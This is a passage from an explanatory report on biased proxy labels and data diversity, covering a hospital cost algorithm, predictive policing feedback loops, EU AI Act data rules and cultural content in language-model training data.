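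Kondapally and colleagues also tried adding the kind of example that Hofmann and colleagues had found missing. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the disparity fell for half of the 12 traits and grew for several others. When it rated them together, the disparity fell for four and grew for eight. The model had learned to match particular scores, but this did not carry over reliably to comparing tweets.

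Other dialects can also trigger stereotypes. Kondapally and colleagues cite similar findings for German dialects, and Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports a study in which models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes.

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators because they are fast and cheap. Although Törnberg's 19 models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, 18 of them leaned the same way on toxicity. A majority vote among them would therefore pass the old bias on to the next filter's training data.

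## Health-care costs as a measure of illness

American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It favoured White patients over sicker Black ones because its developer had used the cost of treatment as a proxy label for illness. Unlike the labels from annotators who misread a dialect, these labels were accurate records of what each patient's treatment had cost, and the data covered Black patients well.

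*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) traced the source of the fault. Outsiders can seldom examine how such products work, but these researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' medical records, so they could find the cause of the bias as well as measure it.

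### Choosing patients for extra care

The hospital ran a care-management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

This algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

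The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30 percent in death rates.

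Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to see how this affected admission. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients identified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking people at random from those with the same scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent.

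### Right about costs

The algorithm was fair when judged by how well it predicted costs. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year, and care for White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who compared predicted and actual costs for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

The problem was that costs did not reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in dealings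 with doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which patients with Black doctors accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

Black patients cost less per active condition than White patients, but average annual costs don't show this because Black patients had more conditions. Black patients cost $8,442 a year on average and had 1.90 active conditions each, while White patients cost $7,540 and had 1.20. That is about $4,440 per condition for Black patients and $6,280 for White patients, a ratio of 0.71.

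### Five conditions or seven

An invented example with nearly the same ratio shows why more data would not have helped. Suppose group A receives $2,000 of care a year for each chronic condition and group B receives $1,400. The algorithm uses last year's bills, so it can predict next year's accurately. Patients enter the programme when their predicted cost reaches $9,000.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
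|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| 5 | **$10,000** | $7,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $8,400 |
| 7 | $14,000 | **$9,800** |

A patient from group A qualifies for the program with five conditions, but a patient from group B needs seven. Someone from B with six conditions is therefore left out, while a healthier person from A gets a nurse.

As with the invented firm's hiring records, more data only make the algorithm's estimates of these figures more precise. Suppose the bills of patients from B with six conditions have a standard deviation of $3,000. An average based on 25 such patients has a standard error of $600, so there is a 16 percent chance that it exceeds $9,000 and the algorithm lets them all in by mistake. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is $30 and the mistake almost never happens. Small samples usually harm a minority, but in this example their random error gives these patients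 their only chance of being let in.

Balancing the groups does not help either. If B's share of the file rises from 12 to 50 percent, a person from B with five conditions still costs $7,000, and the algorithm still correctly predicts $7,000.

The selection becomes fairer if the algorithm has less information. Suppose it is given only the number of conditions, without bills or anything else that distinguishes the groups. It must then predict the same average cost per condition for both groups. In the balanced file this is $1,700, so patients in either group need six conditions to enter. In the file with 12 percent from B it is $1,928, and they need five. Equally ill people now have an equal chance of admission, although in the balanced file the prediction for a patient with five conditions is now wrong by $1,500 in either group.

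This reverses the usual advice, which is to reduce error by recording more about each person. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2024) re-examined the hospital case to see how the choice of predictors affects which patients an algorithm picks. Leaving out predictors is a limited remedy, though, because the real algorithm already left out race and could still predict the lower spending on Black patients from its other inputs. Removing all of those inputs would also discard much of the information about who was ill.

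### Checking a label against health

The way to find such a fault is to compare the label with a separate measure of the thing one wants, group by group. Let R be the algorithm's score and H a measure of health that played no part in the label. The selection is fair in this sense if, for every score r,

E[H | R = r, group A] = E[H | R = r, group B]

where E is the average. An auditor sorts patients by score, takes those with about the same score, and works out the average of H for each group. In the invented example, patients with a predicted cost of $14,000 have seven conditions if they come from A and ten if they come from B. The same test with cost in place of H would show no difference at all, so everything depends on choosing a measure other than the label.

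The comparison needs a score, a group and a measure of health for each patient, and the hospital had all three. *AI Health Literacy as a Foundation for Responsible AI in Healthcare* suggests that the data scientists who chose cost, the compliance staff who could have audited the scores, and the doctors who used them might have caught the problem but perhaps lacked the knowledge. Training would help, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time can hardly notice that one group has, on average, one more chronic condition than another.

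Although more diverse data did not help with training, they do help with this check, as with any audit of a small group. If the number of conditions among high-scoring patients has a standard deviation of 2.5, an average gap of one condition between Black and White patients is clear with 500 Black and 2,500 White patients, but could be due to chance with only 20 Black patients.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the bias, so the health-literacy paper is also too cautious when it describes the findings as limited to one algorithm at one medical centre. Obermeyer and colleagues add that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted cost. The industry therefore rewards algorithms for predicting cost, which is what caused the bias.

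### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

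| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but had much less effect on the other columns. Every row used the same patients, so none of the increase came from adding Black patients to the data.

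Even a hospital or insurer that cared only about saving money would do better to predict avoidable cost, because care management saves money by preventing crises, while increasing spending on things like primary care. It would also admit more Black patients as a result. The second row is therefore fairly good evidence against one defence of the original label, which is that the programme should look for expensive patients because it is run partly to save money.

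The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the original label, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the new label, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. The manufacturer kept the same patients, predictors and training process.

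That is a far bigger improvement than most attempts to diversify data have achieved, but the 84 percent figure may overstate how much the new label helped. The label's health component presumably drew on the same diagnoses that the researchers used to measure the excess. If those diagnoses miss more illness in one group than in another, neither the label nor the test would reflect it.

### Illness that nobody has diagnosed

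A chronic condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and people who have trouble seeing a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. If every measure of health depends on access to care, using diagnoses instead of cost might just replace one biased label with another.

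The objection is right about the direction of the error, but the size of the error also matters. Suppose doctors diagnose 90 percent of the conditions in group A and a smaller share in group B. The invented example gives costs per diagnosed condition. A patient from A who enters with five diagnosed conditions really has 5.6 on average. The table shows how many conditions a patient from B must really have to enter, first if the programme selects by cost and then if it admits anyone with five diagnoses.

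| Share of B's conditions diagnosed | Real conditions at entry, by cost | Real conditions at entry, by diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 75% | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 11.7 | 8.3 |

In the middle row, B's disadvantage shrinks from 3.8 conditions to 1.1. Diagnoses do better than cost in every row because a missed diagnosis lowers both measures, while undertreatment after a diagnosis lowers only cost. But an auditor who measured health by diagnoses would report that the gap had closed completely, which is true only in the first row.

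Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, recommend working through possibilities like these when something important goes unrecorded, and give access to care as one example. They ask modellers to state their assumptions about it and test how much their conclusions would change if those assumptions were wrong.

Auditors can also use measures that depend less on a doctor's judgement. A blood sugar reading doesn't change with the doctor's opinion of the patient, although somebody still has to order the test. A survey that tests a random sample of people, whether or not they see a doctor, would avoid even that problem. Emergency visits may err in the other direction, since people without regular care can end up in hospital with illnesses that a clinic would have controlled. If two measures with opposite weaknesses both show a group to be sicker at the same score, access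 to care is unlikely to explain the result away. (A developer who uses arrests as a measure of crime has nothing like a blood test to compare them with.)

Some medical formulas introduce bias between the test and the diagnosis. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) cites a formula for kidney function whose adjustment for race implies that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. The adjustment could delay a Black patient's access to a transplant, and a label based on the formula would have the same bias. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided the adjustment by comparing patients' levels of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail.

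In 2020, according to the same article, the US Congress asked a federal health agency to review "race- and ethnicity-based algorithms" in health care. Read literally, that description covers the kidney formula but not the cost algorithm, which never used a patient's race. A review that looked only for race among an algorithm's inputs would not have flagged the cost algorithm.

### What Article 10 asks of the data

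The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a test of whether a law could catch such a fault. Article 10 sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its current wording. The best-known rule, in paragraph 3, requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as error-free and complete as possible for the system's purpose.

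The hospital algorithm would probably have met that rule. Its data included Black patients, and the costs were correct. A regulator might argue that costs are not relevant to finding sick people, but the developer could correctly reply that costs and illness are closely correlated.

Paragraph 2 contains more useful clauses. Point (d) requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Here, the developer would have had to write something like "a patient's costs next year measure the patient's need for care". A reader could then ask whether that is equally true of every group. But the clause doesn't require developers to test the assumption.

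Point (f) requires an examination for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and point (g) requires measures against any that developers find. Comparing the scores with health would have met point (f) and exposed the fault, but comparing them with costs would have revealed nothing. Point (f) does not specify which measure to use. It would therefore work best together with point (d), so that developers identify the doubtful assumption under point (d) and check it under point (f).

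Point (f) also specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. This algorithm could be one, because the programme increases spending on primary care for the people it admits. Their higher bills may make them look needier the next year than equally ill people it turned away.

Article 9 also requires developers to test each system against metrics that they have chosen in advance and that suit its purpose. A developer who followed the actuaries and chose accuracy in predicting cost would have passed with a good score. A careful developer or regulator could use the Act to catch the problem, but a careless developer could complete most of the paperwork without noticing it.

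### Whether the Act would cover such an algorithm

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an algorithm can become one in two main ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. A public health service that used the American algorithm might be covered. A private hospital choosing among its own patients probably would not be, unless it acted for a public authority.

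The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives two examples close to this case. A system that decides who gets priority for limited home-care hours is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided nobody uses its results to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. The hospital algorithm belongs with the first example because it put patients above the 97th percentile forward for scarce places, although a developer might describe it as only identifying people who need care.

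The doctors' involvement would not change this, since the European Commission states that human review does not alter what a system is for. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile individuals. Predicting a person's medical costs from their health records is very likely profiling.

An algorithm is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. Medical devices are covered by such laws. Whether software that ranks patients for a programme counts as a medical device depends on its stated purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that proposed changes to the rules for medical software may change which products need an outside assessment.

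### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk through product law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the Omnibus from a larger package and sped up its passage so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline.

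The Omnibus did not change the clauses on representative data, assumptions and bias. It may weaken them for medical devices, because it lets the Commission limit duties under the Act, including those in Article 10, when product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

A more helpful change lets more organisations look for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, which is needed to compare ethnic groups. The original Article 10 allowed an exception, but only for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of all AI systems and the organisations that use them. A hospital can now rely on the exception even if its algorithm is not high-risk, and does not have to wait until 2027.

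Article 4a applies only if the check cannot be done with other data, such as anonymised records. The organisation must protect the data, explain in its records why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It also may not give any other party access to them. A hospital relying on Article 4a therefore could not pass patients' ethnic origin to university researchers or the algorithm's manufacturer, so its own staff would have to make the comparison. Article 4a does not require hospitals to make this comparison, and a hospital that has never recorded its patients' ethnic origin would first have to ask them.

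## Police records as a measure of crime

Police forces use records of past offences to predict where crime will happen next. The records are a proxy label for crime, as the cost of care was for illness. The predictions determine where officers patrol, the patrols affect which offences officers find, and those offences become the next training data. This feedback arose only slightly, if at all, with the hospital algorithm. Diverse data here means records from more than one source, such as victims' reports as well as officers' own discoveries.

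### Predicting places

Place-based prediction estimates how much crime each small area of a city will have over the next day or shift. The best-studied program, PredPol, uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It borrows its method from the study of earthquakes: a burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its estimate of the crime rate in an area at time t as

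λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's usual rate, and the sum runs over earlier offences, which occurred at times tᵢ. Every offence adds θ further expected offences in total, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the effect halves about once a week. According to Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side, and officers get a map of the boxes with the highest estimates, which they patrol between calls.

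The formula can only count offences recorded in the police database. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6 percent. The police share must be much higher for drug offences, since neither the buyer nor the seller is likely to call the police. Records of drug crime therefore depend heavily on where officers look.

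### Drug offences in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, without police data, to find out how far police records differ from actual drug crime. They built a synthetic population, a list of invented residents who together resemble the city's real ones. According to the American Mathematical Society, they used the 2010 census for residents' sex, age, race, household income and home location. They then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how likely each resident was to have used illegal drugs.

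The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city. Police records were not. Neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. (HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that "arrests" was a simplification, because the data also included drug incidents that led to no arrest.)

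Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents with extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. In a further simulation, they assumed that police would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those offences to its data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most of the crime was in the places it had already chosen. *To predict and serve?* concludes that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

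The health survey is probably the better guide to drug use, because people have less reason to hide it from health researchers than from the police. But national rates may miss local differences, and a survey of use does not measure selling, which police may have been looking for. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not involve predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The study shows what the algorithm does with lopsided records, but not how lopsided the records were in cities that used it.

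### Two districts with equal crime

To see how the loop works, suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but police have been sending 70 percent of their patrols to North. A patrol finds one offence on average in either district, so last year's 1,000 patrols produced 700 records from North and 300 from South. Police now use each year's records to plan the next year's 1,000 patrols.

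| Rule for planning patrols | Patrols this year (North, South) | Records kept this year | Patrols next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | 700, 300 | 700, 300 | 700, 300 |
| All to the district with more records | 1,000, 0 | 1,000, 0 | 1,000, 0 |
| In proportion, with a discount for patrols | 700, 300 | 210, 210 | 500, 500 |

Under the proportional rule, the old split never changes. As with the invented firm's hiring records, an accuracy test would not reveal the mistake, because 70 percent of new records do come from North. Sending every patrol to the district with more records is worse, because police then learn nothing about South.

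Chance makes the proportional rule less predictable. Ensign and colleagues model a program that keeps all its records and sends out one patrol at a time, choosing a district at random with odds that match the records so far. If crime is equal in the two districts, the long-run split varies randomly from run to run, but its average equals the starting split. Its standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)/(n + 1)), where s is North's starting share and n is the number of starting records. That is about 14 percentage points with 10 records split 7 to 3, and 1.4 points with 1,000 records split 700 to 300. A longer history with the same split therefore makes the program more likely to stay close to the old pattern of patrols.

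If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the same model ends up sending every patrol to the one with more crime. If a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding an offence in North and an 11 percent chance in South, the right split, in proportion to crime, would give South 52.4 percent of patrols. But South would then have more patrols as well as more offences found per patrol, so it would supply 54.8 percent of the new records. That raises its share of patrols, which raises its share of records again, and Ensign and colleagues proved that this continues until South gets every patrol.

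Their correction, in the last row of the table, discounts offences that police found because the program sent them to that district. It keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. This keeps 30 percent of North's 700 records and 70 percent of South's 300, or 210 each. The correction changes only the records that go into the prediction program.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on two Oakland neighbourhoods that began with 609 and 379 recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. In their simple model, it ended up with all of them without the correction, but its share settled near 56.7 percent with it. With PredPol's algorithm, the corrected share kept fluctuating around that figure.

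Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports match true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the researchers' formula gives the first neighbourhood about 60 percent of patrols without any correction. An accurate second source of data therefore removes most of the error in this model.

The correction also assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If officers in North search twice as many people and record two offences per patrol, their 1,400 records shrink to 420 after the discount, against South's 210, and North still appears to have twice as much crime. Sending some patrols to districts chosen at random has the same weakness, though it guarantees some information about every district. It also uses police time in places that may need it less.

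### Records from unlawful policing

Some police records are unreliable because officers broke the law when they made them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems during periods of publicly documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. The evidence came from government investigations and court cases. In nine of the 13, records from the unlawful period were available to train or inform the systems.

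"Dirty data" in this sense includes both arrests based on planted evidence and crimes that police kept out of the statistics. In a survey of retired New York police commanders, more than a hundred said that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Media reports described precinct commanders who talked victims out of filing complaints, and officers who planted drugs on innocent people to meet quotas. These practices make serious crime look rarer than it is and minor crime look more common, so no single adjustment could correct both.

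The paper examines three places in detail. Chicago had fed such data directly into its system. In New Orleans, the researchers saw an extremely high risk that this had happened or could happen. Police in Maricopa County, Arizona, had disclosed too little for anyone to assess the risk properly.

Richardson and colleagues show that tainted records were available to these systems, but not how much the records changed the predictions. Measuring that would require running a system with and without the records, or comparing its predictions with an independent measure of crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) also point out, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, that the case studies mostly concern systems that score people rather than places. Chicago's "heat list", for example, named about 400 people as likely to be involved in violence.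 One was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violent crime. A police commander visited him in 2013 and warned him not to commit any further crimes.

When courts order a police force to reform, they rarely address its existing records. PredPol has recommended training on two to five years of data, so unlawful conduct could affect predictions for years after it stops. Leaving out arrests would remove many false charges from the training data, but the data would still lack the complaints that victims never filed.

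### Victims' reports in Bogotá

PredPol has told critics that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. The makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said that their crime data came from victims' reports. This is a reasonable answer to the Oakland study, but it holds only if victims in different districts are about equally likely to go to the police.

Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when they are not. They used a survey in which the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia, asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they reported it. The table shows four of the city's 19 urban districts in the first half of 2014. Multiplying the first two columns gives the last.

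| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported the crime | Residents who reported a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3% |
| Antonio Nariño | 15% | 33% | 5.0% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6% |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 1.8% |

Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the city, but less than half as much reported crime per resident as Antonio Nariño.

The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates. They trained one model, similar to PredPol's, on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model picked 50 one-kilometre squares, about 6 percent of the city, as hot spots. The model trained on all crimes picked about the right number in every district, while the one trained on reported crimes picked 20 percent of the right number in Usaquén and 126 percent in Kennedy. On average, a square in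 Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before that model would pick it.

If police know the reporting rates, they can divide each district's predictions by its rate. This correction brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the right figure, but the model often picked the wrong squares because small numbers of reports vary a lot by chance. A square in Usaquén with 20 crimes produces 2.6 reports on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Dividing by 0.13 gives the right average of 20 but raises the standard deviation to 12. Reporting rates may also differ within a district, and measuring that would take separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. The main American survey covers about 95,000 households, and the government publishes its reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

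No one can safely guess the direction of the error either. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults by one Black person on another, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations, although Black Americans might be expected to report fewer crimes because they trust the police less. Neighbourhood poverty also had no consistent link with reporting. Using victims' reports therefore removes the direct dependence on patrols but introduces a different error, whose size and direction vary from city to city.

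*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that compares an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. Police could use unusual patterns to decide where to investigate, but the paper cautions that these patterns are not estimates of how much crime is missing from the records.

Accurate reporting rates help only if police use them. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, describes an experiment with 182 Colombian police captains. The captains received the number of reports from two invented neighbourhoods and could see the reporting rates. For example, 120 reports at a rate of 75 percent mean 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a rate of 50 percent mean 200, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime. The captains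 chose the right neighbourhood 77 percent of the time when the rates did not affect the answer, and 41 percent of the time when they did. An algorithm that adjusted for the rates did not help on average, because the captains who ignored the rates also overruled the algorithm.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

The strongest field evidence against the critics comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol, made either by an algorithm like PredPol's or by a police analyst. The source was chosen at random, and officers did not know which they had. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

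*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests when police used the algorithm's maps with arrests when they used the analysts' maps. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either in the divisions as a whole (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes marked on the maps (p = 0.40). Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent in the analysts' boxes.

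This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the ethnic mix of arrests much worse than analysts did. As Brantingham and colleagues say, it does not show that the arrests were fair in either case. They also lacked data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design was poorly suited to finding a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions and added to the same records. Akpinar and colleagues note that the researchers had ties to PredPol. Still, the maps were assigned at random, which makes the comparison more convincing than an ordinary company study.

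Jabri instead studied how telling police to patrol a box affects crime and arrests there. In November 2019, an American jurisdiction of more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but stopped showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had been shown with similar ones that they had not. Patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes. They also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests after traffic incidents and in arrests for serious violent crime. The gap for violent crime widened mainly because arrests of white people fell.

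These results are compatible with those from Los Angeles. An algorithm can be no worse than an analyst at choosing where to send extra patrols, even if those patrols affect Black and white residents differently whoever chooses.

Jabri's results also show that the loop can run in either direction. A patrolled box drops down the program's list if patrols deter burglars, because there are fewer burglaries to report, but it rises if patrols mostly uncover traffic offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. Which crimes the program counts therefore matters more than how many records it has. Simulations often leave out deterrence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) acknowledges this omission in its own model of Baltimore, and suggests that the direction of the bias could flip over longer periods.

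The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined where PredPol sent police. In Los Angeles, the neighbourhoods where the software recommended the most patrol time were poorer and more heavily Latino than the city as a whole. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the recommended neighbourhoods had three times the city's average Latino population. These figures show who lived with the extra patrols, but not whether the predictions were wrong, because there was no independent count of crime in those neighbourhoods.

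### Use up to 2026

Several American cities stopped using or banned place-based prediction soon after these debates. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June. Oakland banned it in January 2021, although the predictions in Lum and Isaac's study had not come from a system in use there.

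R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, still treats the method as one of the strategies American policymakers have to weigh. In Britain, SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists the prediction of crime hot spots among the uses of AI that police are testing or have adopted. The British government wants to buy police technology centrally so that forces can adopt it faster, and UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026) announced on 25 November that a committee would examine the plan. Central buying could make it easier to demand proper tests, but it could also spread one product's faults to every force.

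Some newer systems predict people's behaviour from data that police did not collect. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted a report by 404 Media that the US Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass their results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Bank records do not depend on where officers have patrolled, so in that respect they are more independent than arrest records. But if the units learn from searches of the stopped drivers, they will have results only for people they selected, and cannot tell how often searches of other people would have found the same things.

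## Language models and the world's cultures

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Their training data, often in a hundred languages or more, is much broader than police records, which are narrow because they depend on where officers look and who calls them. For language models, more diverse data means text in more languages or about more places. Such text can make a model fluent in Hindi or Danish, but it is less clear that the model then better reflects how Indians or Danes live and what they think.

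### From web pages to an assistant

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages, and learns to predict what comes next. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. Suppose a page reads "For Diwali, the family lit the lamps". If the model gave "lamps" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, and if it gave 0.9, the penalty is 0.1. The model learns about festivals as a by-product of prediction, if enough pages mention them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that where developers have described their data, often at least 90 percent of it is English.

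The later stages of training use far fewer examples. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to favour answers like the ones chosen. Many developers also add worked problems, mostly in mathematics, to improve reasoning. These stages turn a text predictor into an assistant and strongly affect how it answers by default.

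### How to test a model for culture

Tests of cultural knowledge have right answers. BLEnD consists of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. In NormAd, the model reads a short scene and judges whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable. In one scene, a woman eats dinner at a friend's home with her left hand, which is rude in India.

Researchers test the values a language model expresses by comparing its answers with people's answers to a survey. The World Values Survey has asked people in about 120 countries hundreds of questions. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of those questions to place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Researchers ask a model the same ten questions, place it on the map and measure its distance from each country.

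Other studies compare the whole spread of answers, because very different spreads can have the same average. On a scale of 1 to 10, a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same average as one where half answer 5 and half answer 6.

### Cultural content at each stage

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs (2026) examined the data for each stage. They had a language model tag 5.6 million examples from ten data sets by subject, task, place and cultural content. Cultural content could be a fact about a tradition, a shared attitude, a social norm, a stereotype or a more general reference. The table shows seven of the data sets.

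| Data set | Use | Languages | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pre-training | 80 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 114 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 64 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 32 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions, from a multilingual community | 109 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preferences, from a multilingual community | 11 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with AI | 103 | 23.9% |

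The preference set has a larger cultural share than the instruction set, although the paper describes a steady decline in that share through the stages. The mix of subjects explains the difference. Mathematics, which rarely has cultural content, supplies 42 percent of the tagged instruction examples and only 4 percent of the preference examples. If the instruction set had the preference set's mix of subjects, it would be about 20 percent cultural, slightly more than the preference set.

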